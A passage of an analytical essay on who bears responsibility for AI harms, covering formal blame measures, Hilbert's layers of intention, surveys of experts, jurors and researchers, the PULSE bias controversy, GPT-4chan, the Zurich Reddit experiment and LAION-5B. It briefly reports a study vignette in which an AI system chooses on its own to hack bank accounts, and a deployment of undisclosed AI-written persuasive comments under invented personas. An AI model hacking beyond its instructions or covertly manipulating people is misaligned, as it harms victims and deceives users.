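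The formulas also leave out power, because k counts changes without regard to who could have made them or how hard they would have been. Keeping a filter counts the same as rebuilding a dataset. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions. In their example, a porch that can bear only 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They score each person 1/2 and would like the first to score more. By their own definition, though, each should score 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. Weights would not change the scores here, since they matter only when causes are redundant. If either load alone had been enough to collapse the porch, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting a dataset gap against a missed test would also require a common unit, like pounds, and nobody has one.

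A contributor's degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on whether it profited. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that the US insurer UnitedHealth used when reviewing patients' care. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If the allegation is true, a company that profited from errors it knew about seems much more blameworthy than an engineer who wrote part of the tool in good faith. Both would still have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the harm required both contributions.

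Finally, Shapley shares depend on how one counts the parties. Suppose the missed test was really two failures by two of the developer's teams, and the harm required both failures as well as the gap and the removed filter. Each of the four then gets a share of 1/4. The developer's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the university group's share falls to 1/4, although the events are the same. These formulas help identify the assumptions in an argument about shares, but they cannot settle it.

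### Hilbert's five layers of intention

Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, starts from what people intended. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article published in the journal PNAS in October, describes an AI system's output as the combined result of human intentions at five layers:

- Layer 0, the objective: an investor or developer chooses what the system will learn to optimise.
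- Layer 1, training: the developer selects data and uses feedback to shape the model's behaviour.
- Layer 2, deployment: a company chooses the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3, use: someone writes a prompt.
- Layer 4, care after deployment: users and operators watch for harm and act when they see it.

Hilbert proposes that courts ask three questions about the party at each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the conduct was the party's own and how specifically it intended this kind of output. The second, causation, is whether the party's choices contributed to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third, apportionment, is what share of responsibility the party should bear, based on the first two answers.

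Hilbert explains the grading with dice. A manufacturer that puts the same number on every face of a die knows what will come up, while a manufacturer of ordinary dice chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of faces, and its developer is responsible for the odds even though it did not choose any particular roll. In the original pharmacy case, the odds of a wrong answer were 3 in 100.

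The software firm fits easily into the scheme because removing the filter was a choice at layer 2, and the firm knew that medical questions would now reach the model. The university group has no clear place because Hilbert assigns layers 0 and 1 to developers and investors, and doesn't list researchers who publish data or methods for others to use.

Hilbert admits that the scheme has a gap, because it is difficult to prove each company's proportional contribution when, for example, one provides the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. He would divide responsibility according to how much each party's intent shaped the harmful output, but gives no way to measure that. When nobody can separate the contributions, he falls back on joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

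His suggested remedies mostly avoid measuring each contributor's share. One is to copy US law on cleaning up pollution, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Another is a common fund like the one for vaccine injuries, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund can pay the customer in the pharmacy case without anyone working out the developer's share, but that also means the developer learns little about what it should have done differently.

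### Does the chain of intention ever break?

Hilbert claims that, in practice, an AI system's output is always connected to human intention, though the connection can weaken. The only exception he allows is a system that replaces its own goals with new ones that do not derive from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this. When one model supplies the training signal for another, he thinks the connection becomes less direct but still leads back to people.

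Taken literally, the claim is hard to deny, because somebody chose every model's objective and at least some of its data. But nearly everything people build results from deliberate choices, so this establishes only that someone contributed to the harm. Matthias's responsibility gap was about prediction and control. In the GPT-4o experiment, the chain of intention was complete, since people had picked both the insecure code and the training method. Yet a company that had accidentally produced the same effect before the experiment could hardly have foreseen it, and under Hilbert's own causation question, its responsibility might be close to nothing. A responsibility gap can therefore exist even when the chain of intention is unbroken.

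Hilbert also relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose to reach their ends. A company that designs a companion chatbot to make users emotionally attached, so that they keep coming back, therefore intends the attachment. But wrong advice about ibuprofen was not a means to anything the developer or the pharmacy wanted. It was a side effect, and people usually deserve blame for side effects because they foresaw them or should have, so responsibility in such cases depends far more on foreseeability than on intention.

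Hilbert describes each layer as the deliberate act of an identifiable person, but the forum answers may have come from strangers using pseudonyms, and anyone can alter an open-weight model and repost it anonymously. These people had intentions, but an injured customer may have no way to find out who they were. Hilbert's claim is best read as a good reason to reject the excuse that "the AI did it", but it doesn't establish that a blameworthy party always exists or that anyone can find one.

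### Whom 272 experts would make responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts who should deal with AI risks, rather than who is to blame after a harm. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had 272 participants from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, participants rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

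| Actor | Who this covers | Reported responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI developer | Creators of foundation models | Median 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governance actor | Those who make or enforce laws and standards | Median 4–5 for most risks |
| Specialised AI developer | Creators of systems for particular uses or industries | No overall range in the main text |
| Deployer | Those who put AI into products, services or their own operations | Moderate to high for many risks |
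| Infrastructure provider | Suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data | Moderate to high for many risks, but comparatively low overall |
| User | Those who use AI without significantly modifying it | Described both as at most moderate and as moderate to high |
| Affected stakeholder | Those whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly | Median 2–3 for most risks |

An expert could give a 5 to every actor on the list, so these ratings are not shares. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as an actor's obligation, capability and causal influence taken together, and they acknowledge that they did not ask about these separately. A regulator might therefore get a 5 for its duty to protect the public, and a developer for helping create the danger.

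The study had no separate category for academic researchers. A university that trained a foundation model could count as a developer, and a group that published a dataset would probably count as an infrastructure provider, like a cloud computing company. Saeri and colleagues say that suppliers of data and computing power have different responsibilities and that grouping them was a limitation. The study therefore doesn't show whether experts hold academics responsible. This omission is striking because universities were the largest employer of the experts, at about 45%, compared with 4% for frontier AI companies.

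The participants' comments show that they did not all agree with the high ratings for developers. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another pointed out that specialised developers often switch on a cloud company's bias detector and trust it to work, which gives the cloud company more responsibility than one would expect from its position. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements like these are largely about values, so more data would not resolve them.

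### Whom the public blames

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. A recent experiment with mock jurors suggests that people also weigh duty and power, which the formula omits.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 US participants two of four stories each about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a weight-loss plan or the deletion of business data. Participants said whether each person or company had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had been able to prevent it, then divided the fault in percentages. Their answers predicted fairly well who received more fault, but predicted the size of the shares much less well. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally,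 one with more of the three features received at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. When a participant had described two parties in exactly the same way, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% for shuffled shares.

At first, participants could also assign fault to the AI system, and 36% did so in at least one story. The experimenters then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with the same split in a story about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another increased the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and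 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its fault went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the remaining shares had to grow to total 100%. The figure falls to 27% if only increases beyond a proportional one are counted. That is still a concern for victims, whose compensation can shrink as their own share of fault grows. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and deployer as one party, reasoning that two companies can settle the matter between themselves by contract, so the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between them.

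In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) treated the developer and the user as separate parties. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated each party from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

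Another of their experiments added a developer. In one version, the developer had found in safety tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally causal and blameworthy in both, which suggests that a company does little to reduce public blame by skipping tests that might reveal a danger. However, the comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and asked only for money in the second. Mentioning the developer also lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

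The way a story describes the software can change how much blame people assign. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user, who had only asked for money, fell from 50 to 28. The user's actions were the same in both versions, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Shapley shares have the same weakness when one party is split into two. A company's lawyers might therefore benefit from describing a product as many separate components.

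Other evidence makes a general theory of public blame hard to support. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran survey experiments on three representative US samples about judges who receive advice from an algorithm. They found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected, whether or not the judge followed the advice. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults in which only 12% ranked the platform that carried harmful AI-generated political content as the most responsible of four parties. Another 32% ranked it second, so some of those who did not put it first still considered it more responsible than other parties.

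### What companies disclose about 1,901 incidents

All of these methods need facts about what each party did and knew, and companies volunteer few of them. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases. For 1,901 of them, they could check a company's filings to the US securities regulator before and after the incident. In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves.

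These filings exist to inform investors, so a company that omits a risk has not necessarily broken the law or covered anything up. The proportion of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed also fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the matching was generous to companies, since a general warning about inaccurate AI could count as disclosing a particular failure. Disclosure also depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 33% of system failures, compared with 98% of harms to society such as disinformation, where there is rarely an individual who can sue.

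The study's coding shows how easily some contributors are left out. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the AI Act's definitions instead of the databases' own labels. One database, for example, had listed both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its systems as "deployers" of that system. The main analysis excluded companies that had supplied only a component, such as a general-purpose model, although including them did not change the results. The coding had no separate role for researchers or dataset builders.

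When they counted incidents by company, they assigned each one to its deployers, divided equally if there were several, and to its providers only if they could identify no deployer. This avoids counting an incident twice, but it would count the pharmacy case entirely against the pharmacy chain and not at all against the developer. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much responsibility each company bears.

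## The argument that researchers do not answer for products

Counts of AI incidents often have no category for researchers, but one entry in the public AI Incident Database attributes an incident to researchers alone. *Incident 165* lists "Duke researchers" as having allegedly developed and deployed a system that harmed people without Caucasian features. The system, PULSE, is a Duke University program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces. In June 2020 it turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man.

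Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought bias of this kind was much more a problem for the engineers who build products than for researchers. Many of his colleagues disagreed, and they were soon arguing about whether researchers are responsible for the effects of their work after publication.

### How PULSE turned Obama white

A blurred picture has lost information, so many different sharp faces would shrink to the same few pixels. Earlier programs in effect averaged these faces, which left hair and skin looking smudged. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that instead searches the possible outputs of StyleGAN, an image generator made by the chip company NVIDIA, for a face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. The result is sharp because StyleGAN generated it, and it shows a person who does not exist.

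Duke announced PULSE in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020). The university explained that PULSE could not identify anyone from security footage, and invited readers to upload their own pictures to one of its websites.

The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), by the Stanford student Andrey Kurenkov, recounts that on June 19 a Twitter user called Bomze posted a notebook, a web page where anyone could easily run a version of the program, and that another user tried it on Obama the next day. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

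LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said NVIDIA had trained StyleGAN mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In another tweet, he said the concern was "not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", because bias has far worse consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper.

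Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, objected to the first tweet, replying that harm from machine learning cannot be reduced to biased datasets. Khari Johnson's 2020 column for VentureBeat quotes a tutorial in which she had argued that fairness is also about society, and that engineers and scientists can't shy away from this.

Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, criticised the second tweet. She told The Verge that the failure to test PULSE on people of colour was negligent. She also said she could not understand how LeCun, who led a company lab that regularly tried to turn its research into products, could overlook the role of research in setting norms for engineers. LeCun denied ever hinting that research plays no such role.

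If so, the two disagreed less than they seemed to. LeCun is right that a biased program that helps the police choose a suspect does more damage than a biased picture on Twitter. But worse consequences don't mean that engineers should be the ones to look for the problem, especially if researchers could find it earlier and with less effort.

### Whether the data was to blame

The argument about datasets also affects who is responsible. The Duke group could blame NVIDIA if the bias came entirely from StyleGAN's training data, but the group was also responsible if the bias came partly from the way PULSE searched for faces.

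Menon and colleagues investigated this after the controversy and concluded that StyleGAN was the most likely source. They cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. They also ran PULSE on 100 pictures from each of several groups, and it found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino people. They did not think these differences explained the problem. However, as they acknowledge, the test only records whether PULSE found a face, so a white face counts as a success for a Black person if it shrinks to the right pixels.

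The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same blurred photo of Obama and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points, but Menon and colleagues saw no effect when they tried many starting points. Later research on this type of image generator partly supports both sides. Maluleke et al. (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs Through the Lens of Race*, found that the racial mix of the generated faces matched that of the training data, as LeCun would expect. But truncation, a common technique for getting better-looking images, made the imbalance worse, and whoever runs the model chooses whether to use it.

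### What the authors did

The Duke group soon acknowledged the bias in PULSE and did not argue that PULSE was only research. In a note added to their code and preserved in one surviving copy, they said that the program produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. They wrote to NVIDIA about this, then added a section on bias to the paper, along with a model card.

Sachit Menon and Alex Damian, two of PULSE's authors, told The Register how they had missed its racial bias (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020). They were undergraduates when they did the work. They picked StyleGAN because it gave the best results, and tested PULSE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because other researchers in the area commonly used it. Menon said about 90% of the people in CelebA are white, and Damian said a test set with more people of colour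 would have revealed the bias.

The Register reported that NVIDIA did not reply to the group. A spokesperson told the publication that the company was always striving to create better datasets and algorithms. In PULSE's case, the academics were themselves users of a company's model, which they had adopted without checking it for bias.

### Four reasons for limiting researchers' responsibility

There is a better case for LeCun's position than the one he made in his tweets. A method for sharpening images has more possible uses than its inventors can examine, and once they publish it, they have little control over who uses it. If they had to guarantee that no harm would follow, they would publish less, and students and small research groups would probably suffer most. Somebody else also has to decide to build a product from the method, and that person can test the product for its actual purpose.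 One participant in the 2020 debate thought that researchers should disclose a dataset's bias but "can't be responsible for every downstream implementation".

The number of uses matters more or less depending on what the researchers needed to foresee. It was obvious that a program that generates faces might work worse for some races than others, even though nobody could have predicted the Obama picture in particular. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had already demonstrated race and gender bias in facial recognition. Menon told The Register that he had tried PULSE on himself and that it often made him, an Indian man, look white. The article doesn't make clear whether he did this before publication, but if he did, the group had a direct warning.

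The PULSE researchers were willing to predict beneficial uses. Their paper mentions medicine, astronomy, microscopy, satellite imagery and photo restoration, and the press release repeats most of the list. Researchers can't reasonably take credit for distant benefits while treating all distant harms as unforeseeable. Medicine is also a worrying example, because PULSE invents plausible detail, which could mislead a doctor reading a scan. Fabian Offert, a critic whom Kurenkov quotes, asked why the group had used faces at all if the method was meant for everything else.

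Treating such a list as a forecast would be unfair, though, because researchers routinely mention applications to explain why a problem is interesting. A reader who builds a medical product based on one sentence has made a serious mistake of their own.

The second reason, lack of control, applies to the published code but much less to the demonstration. The university ran the website where people could upload pictures, so the group could have displayed a warning there or delayed opening it. A public demo also attracts people who will never read the paper's limitations section. However, Kurenkov thinks demos are valuable because they let outsiders find problems, and people discovered this one through Bomze's notebook. The best time for such testing is before a press release invites the public to take part.

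Even with the code, the authors were still able to add warnings and report that their first version had failed to tell users when a search was unsuccessful. These corrections did not reach everyone. One copy of *PULSE* has the first note, which only promises a section on bias, while another has a later note announcing that the section and the model card are ready.

The argument from free inquiry is stronger when the alternative is secrecy. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone (2019) points out that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, recommends both keeping AI research open to all and restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger the public. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine the argument that disclosing a danger helps people defend against it. They think this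 is probably less true of AI than of computer security, where researchers often publish flaws.

PULSE raised no such dilemma, because nobody had to keep anything secret. A commenter in a Reddit discussion of the affair listed precautions that cost no money, such as measuring an algorithm's bias, reporting it, and describing what would have to change before anyone used the algorithm in a product. Others replied that researchers need the standard datasets, flawed or not, to compare their results with earlier work. That is a good reason to run the standard test, but it doesn't justify leaving out other tests.

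The last reason is that someone else chooses to build the product. That person then shares the responsibility, but the researchers are relieved of theirs only if the developer can be expected to find the problem. The Verge noted that many commercial systems use research data and algorithms without adjusting for racial or gender disparities. Alex Polozov, another AI researcher, made a similar point when he replied to LeCun that researchers design models without considering bias and then release them for others to use as they see fit.

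The argument works much better against liability than against a duty of care. It would be unreasonable to make a student pay for every product that uses a method the student published, but not to expect the student to test the method on more than one kind of face and report the result. The experienced researchers who made it customary to skip such tests probably deserve more moral blame than two undergraduates who followed the custom.

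The database's label is harder to defend. The Duke group built PULSE and offered a public demo, so it can loosely count as both developer and deployer. But *Incident 165* doesn't list NVIDIA, which made StyleGAN, or Bomze, whose notebook spread the program, in either role. An automated classification in the same entry lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk.

### Ethics rules at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference organisers have some power over what researchers test and disclose. In a report on publication norms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) argued that organisers and journal editors share responsibility for risky papers. Readers take publication as a sign that experts have checked the work, which can give them a false sense of security. The institute wanted people from outside the field to review papers for risks.

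In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a rule that every submitted paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Reviewers could also flag a paper for separate ethical review. The rule did not apply to PULSE, which appeared at a different conference.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, and in 2023 it adopted a code of ethics. The 2025 checklist asked authors whether their work followed the code, whether they had discussed the work's positive and negative effects on society, and what safeguards they had put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors who left out the checklist faced rejection without review, but those who answered "no" to a question did not if they gave a good reason. Ethics reviewers could comment on flagged papers,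 but the programme chairs made the decisions.

The checklist's instructions contain a useful test of foreseeability. Authors should mention a harmful application if their work leads directly to it, as when a better image generator makes deepfakes easier to produce. They don't need to mention deepfakes if they have invented a general way to train neural networks faster, even though it would also speed up the training of deepfake models. By this test, PULSE should have discussed problems with faces.

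Evidence that these rules change research is limited. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the 2020 statements and found that they varied a good deal in how specific they were about consequences. Their study covers only what researchers wrote after the work was finished. A Stanford programme instead requires a statement before it releases certain grants. In a survey after its first year, 58% of participating researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. This result is more encouraging, although the researchers were judging their own behaviour.

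Conference rules also have an obvious gap, because a researcher can put a model online without submitting a paper to anyone.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4chan

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes how the company then released four sizes of the model over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, while it and outside partners studied the risks. (Solaiman was the lead author of OpenAI's own 2019 report on the release.)

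Critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, months before OpenAI released the original, which shows how little one organisation can achieve if others don't follow the same norm. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked or may have been unnecessary, and there is no way to tell from one release.

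Staged release can also fail for practical reasons. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by letting people use it on the company's machines, but according to Solaiman someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman also found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2, especially to the powerful models of large companies. Companies withhold models to protect them from competitors as well as out of concern about misuse.

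The GPT-4chan case involved an attempt to enforce a norm after a model's release. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained an open-weight language model on years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other abuse. He then had bots post thousands of the model's messages on the board without telling the board's users. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which later blocked access to it.

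Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a public statement condemning Kilcher, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as to detect it, but saw no reasonable case for releasing the bots on people. Kilcher called the project a prank and replied that his critics had not pointed to any actual harm.

The signatories were right that an act can be irresponsible even if nobody can identify a victim, because the duty to take precautions applies before anyone is harmed. But the only penalty their statement could impose was a loss of reputation, which is a weak restraint on someone whose audience is mostly outside the profession. Only Hugging Face, a company, could restrict the model.

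### What researchers think they are responsible for

A 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, found that 59% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, think professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release. Solaiman cites this survey but reports the figure as about half.

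Participants also answered a different question, which was whether they considered it unethical to create and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Michael and colleagues meant this to measure whether researchers felt responsible for misuse, but they admit that the question was vague about how easy the misuse had to be and how the system was released. A person might think a release unethical and still put most of the responsibility on whoever misuses the system. The 59% includes people who agreed only weakly and leaves out those who did not take a side.

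The survey covered 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. Women agreed more often than men (74% against 53%). Participants knew that their field was divided, and their average prediction that 57% of colleagues would agree was fairly accurate.

A much larger survey in the summer of 2024 found somewhat more support for responsibility. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two thirds of the 4,260 AI researchers surveyed agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should have to answer for what those systems do in the world. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the difference does not show that opinion had changed since 2022. "The people who create AI systems" could also mean companies, and 77% of the participants worked at universities or research organisations,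 so some may have been assigning responsibility to somebody else.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many were. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, nearly a quarter of the researchers who replied mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are mostly things that users do. Only 3% mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for their research and society answers for what people do with the results. They also stress that researchers did not regard the technology as morally neutral, and most wanted limits on the data that companies could use for training.

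Only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey, and those interested in questions about responsibility may have been more likely to reply. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that the public and researchers differed on who should make sure AI is safe to use.

The British public seems to blame companies much more than individuals. YouGov asked who was most accountable when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Of those asked, 56% named the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% named the researchers or engineers involved. The question was about company employees, so people might answer differently about academics who ran a system themselves.

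### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

For about four months from late 2024, academics at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive language models were by using them to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers also had a model guess the other user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument to that user.

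The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that users had not agreed to take part and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that telling people would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that society needed to know how well AI could manipulate opinion.

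None of the four reasons for limiting researchers' responsibility helps the university team much. The team chose a single use for the models and controlled which comments appeared, and its work reached the people it affected without going through another company. The companies that developed the language models were upstream suppliers, and the team was the deployer, though it had no product to sell. LeCun's contrast between a paper and a deployed product does not cover this case, because the research consisted of deploying the system.

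Free inquiry is the only one of the four that still has some force, because secret persuasion is hard to study without secrecy. But psychology has long faced this problem, and its researchers normally need advance approval to deceive participants and have to explain the deception afterwards. The forum's users also bore the risk of gaining knowledge that benefits society as a whole.

The case also shows that blame differs from accountability. After the experiment was over, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. A university ethics committee had considered the plans in 2024 and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

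## University datasets and models that end up in company products

The Zurich team put its own system in front of the public. More often, research material reaches the public through a company, in roughly five steps:

1. Researchers collect data, often by copying it from websites, under laws and customs that give research more freedom than business.
2. They publish the data, or a model they have trained on it, so that others can check and extend the work.
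3. They attach a licence, which may permit uses that the photographers, writers or people in the pictures never agreed to.
4. A company trains its own model on the data, or adapts the published model.
5. The company sells access to the result.

A university dataset or model may end up in a company product without anyone breaking a rule. But research gets extra freedom because it produces public knowledge without making a profit, and that reason no longer applies to the product.

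### Baio's charge of "data laundering"

In September 2022 the technologist and blogger Andy Baio argued that companies avoid accountability, and perhaps liability, when they leave data collection and model training to universities and non-profits. He called this practice "data laundering". One of his examples was Make-A-Video, a Meta system that generated short videos from text and was trained partly on WebVid-10M, a dataset of more than ten million captioned clips. Researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, had taken the clips from the website of Shutterstock, which licenses stock photos and footage, relying on a British copyright exception for non-commercial research.

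The researchers built WebVid-10M for their own work on searching videos, and Meta named it openly in its paper. "Laundering" describes this poorly because the word suggests an intent to hide where the material came from. Make-A-Video was also only a research announcement at the time, so Baio had to presume that a product would follow.

His argument about the effect is more convincing. The exception covered the clips because a university had collected them for non-commercial research, and Meta was not a university doing such research. Meta almost certainly knew the source, since the clips carried Shutterstock's watermark. It could also have paid for footage. In January 2023 Shutterstock announced an agreement that let Meta use its library to train models.

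### Who made Stable Diffusion

Baio made the same charge about Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Its history is unusually well documented because the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, over it, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith set out the evidence in her High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

The method behind Stable Diffusion came from CompVis, a university research group in Munich, working with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. They published a paper, code and an early model in December 2021, without any involvement from Stability. In March 2022 LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, filtered from a public archive of web pages. Stability then let Robin Rombach of CompVis and a colleague use computers it rented from Amazon,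 and the group trained Stable Diffusion there on parts of LAION-5B.

| Party | What it contributed | What it offered the public in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Links and captions | LAION-5B, already public since March |
| CompVis | The method, code and training, with Esser | Code and weights on its own web pages |
| Runway | Esser, who led the release with Rombach | No separate service for this version |
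| Stability AI | Computing for the training and for LAION, and some part in development | Access through an API and its commercial website, DreamStudio |

By October, Stability's founder Emad Mostaque was claiming more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users. Rombach joined the company that autumn as head of research.

Stability therefore provided its support before the researchers had trained the model, earlier than the five steps suggest. A company that supplies the computers can insist on checks first. Even if it writes none of the code, it has a stronger duty to prevent harm than a company that finds a finished dataset online and can only choose whether to use it.

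Some of those involved understood that the word "academic" could protect them. Two weeks before the public release, an engineer at Hugging Face suggested in a chat that the university's model and Stability's service should have different names. If someone used the open model to generate "horrible things", he wrote, people could reply that it was purely academic and came with a warning against using it in production. If they shared a name, the two "may be hard to disentangle". This is limited evidence for Baio's suspicion, because the engineer worked for neither Stability nor CompVis and the name stayed the same. The model and the service also did differ, since the service had safeguards that a downloaded copy could lack.

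Stability claimed a larger role in Stable Diffusion when it believed it owned the model. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5, and Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability withdrew the request.

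### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that LAION-5B contained links to sexual abuse images of children. LAION had published an estimate with each link of how likely the image was to be unsafe. Thiel used these estimates to choose which links to check, then used software to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so that nobody had to look at them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount, partly because many links had stopped working.

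That is fewer than one entry in a million, but each confirmed image records a crime against a child, and anyone who had downloaded the whole collection probably possessed thousands of them. Their effect on Stable Diffusion's output is harder to establish. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence, but a model can also produce such pictures by combining what it has learned about children and about adult pornography.

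LAION took LAION-5B and an earlier dataset offline at once. In August 2024 it published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Stability said it had filtered its training data and that Runway, not Stability, had released version 1.5, the version that worried Thiel most. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report, and described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. Other people had already copied it and still offer it.

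LAION deserves credit for the repair, but it had been warned. In October 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe described pornography and misogynistic content in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. LAION still released LAION-5B, which was more than ten times as large, without first comparing it against known abuse images, as it later arranged to do. Peer reviewers did not prevent this either. NeurIPS already had ethics review when it gave the LAION-5B paper an award in 2022.

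Stability disclosed less about its models as its control over them grew. The model cards for the first versions disclosed that the training data contained adult material, and the card for version 2.0 added that Stability had filtered it. According to the judgment, the cards for the later XL models did not describe how the company had trained them and no longer mentioned adult material.

### How courts have treated LAION and Stability

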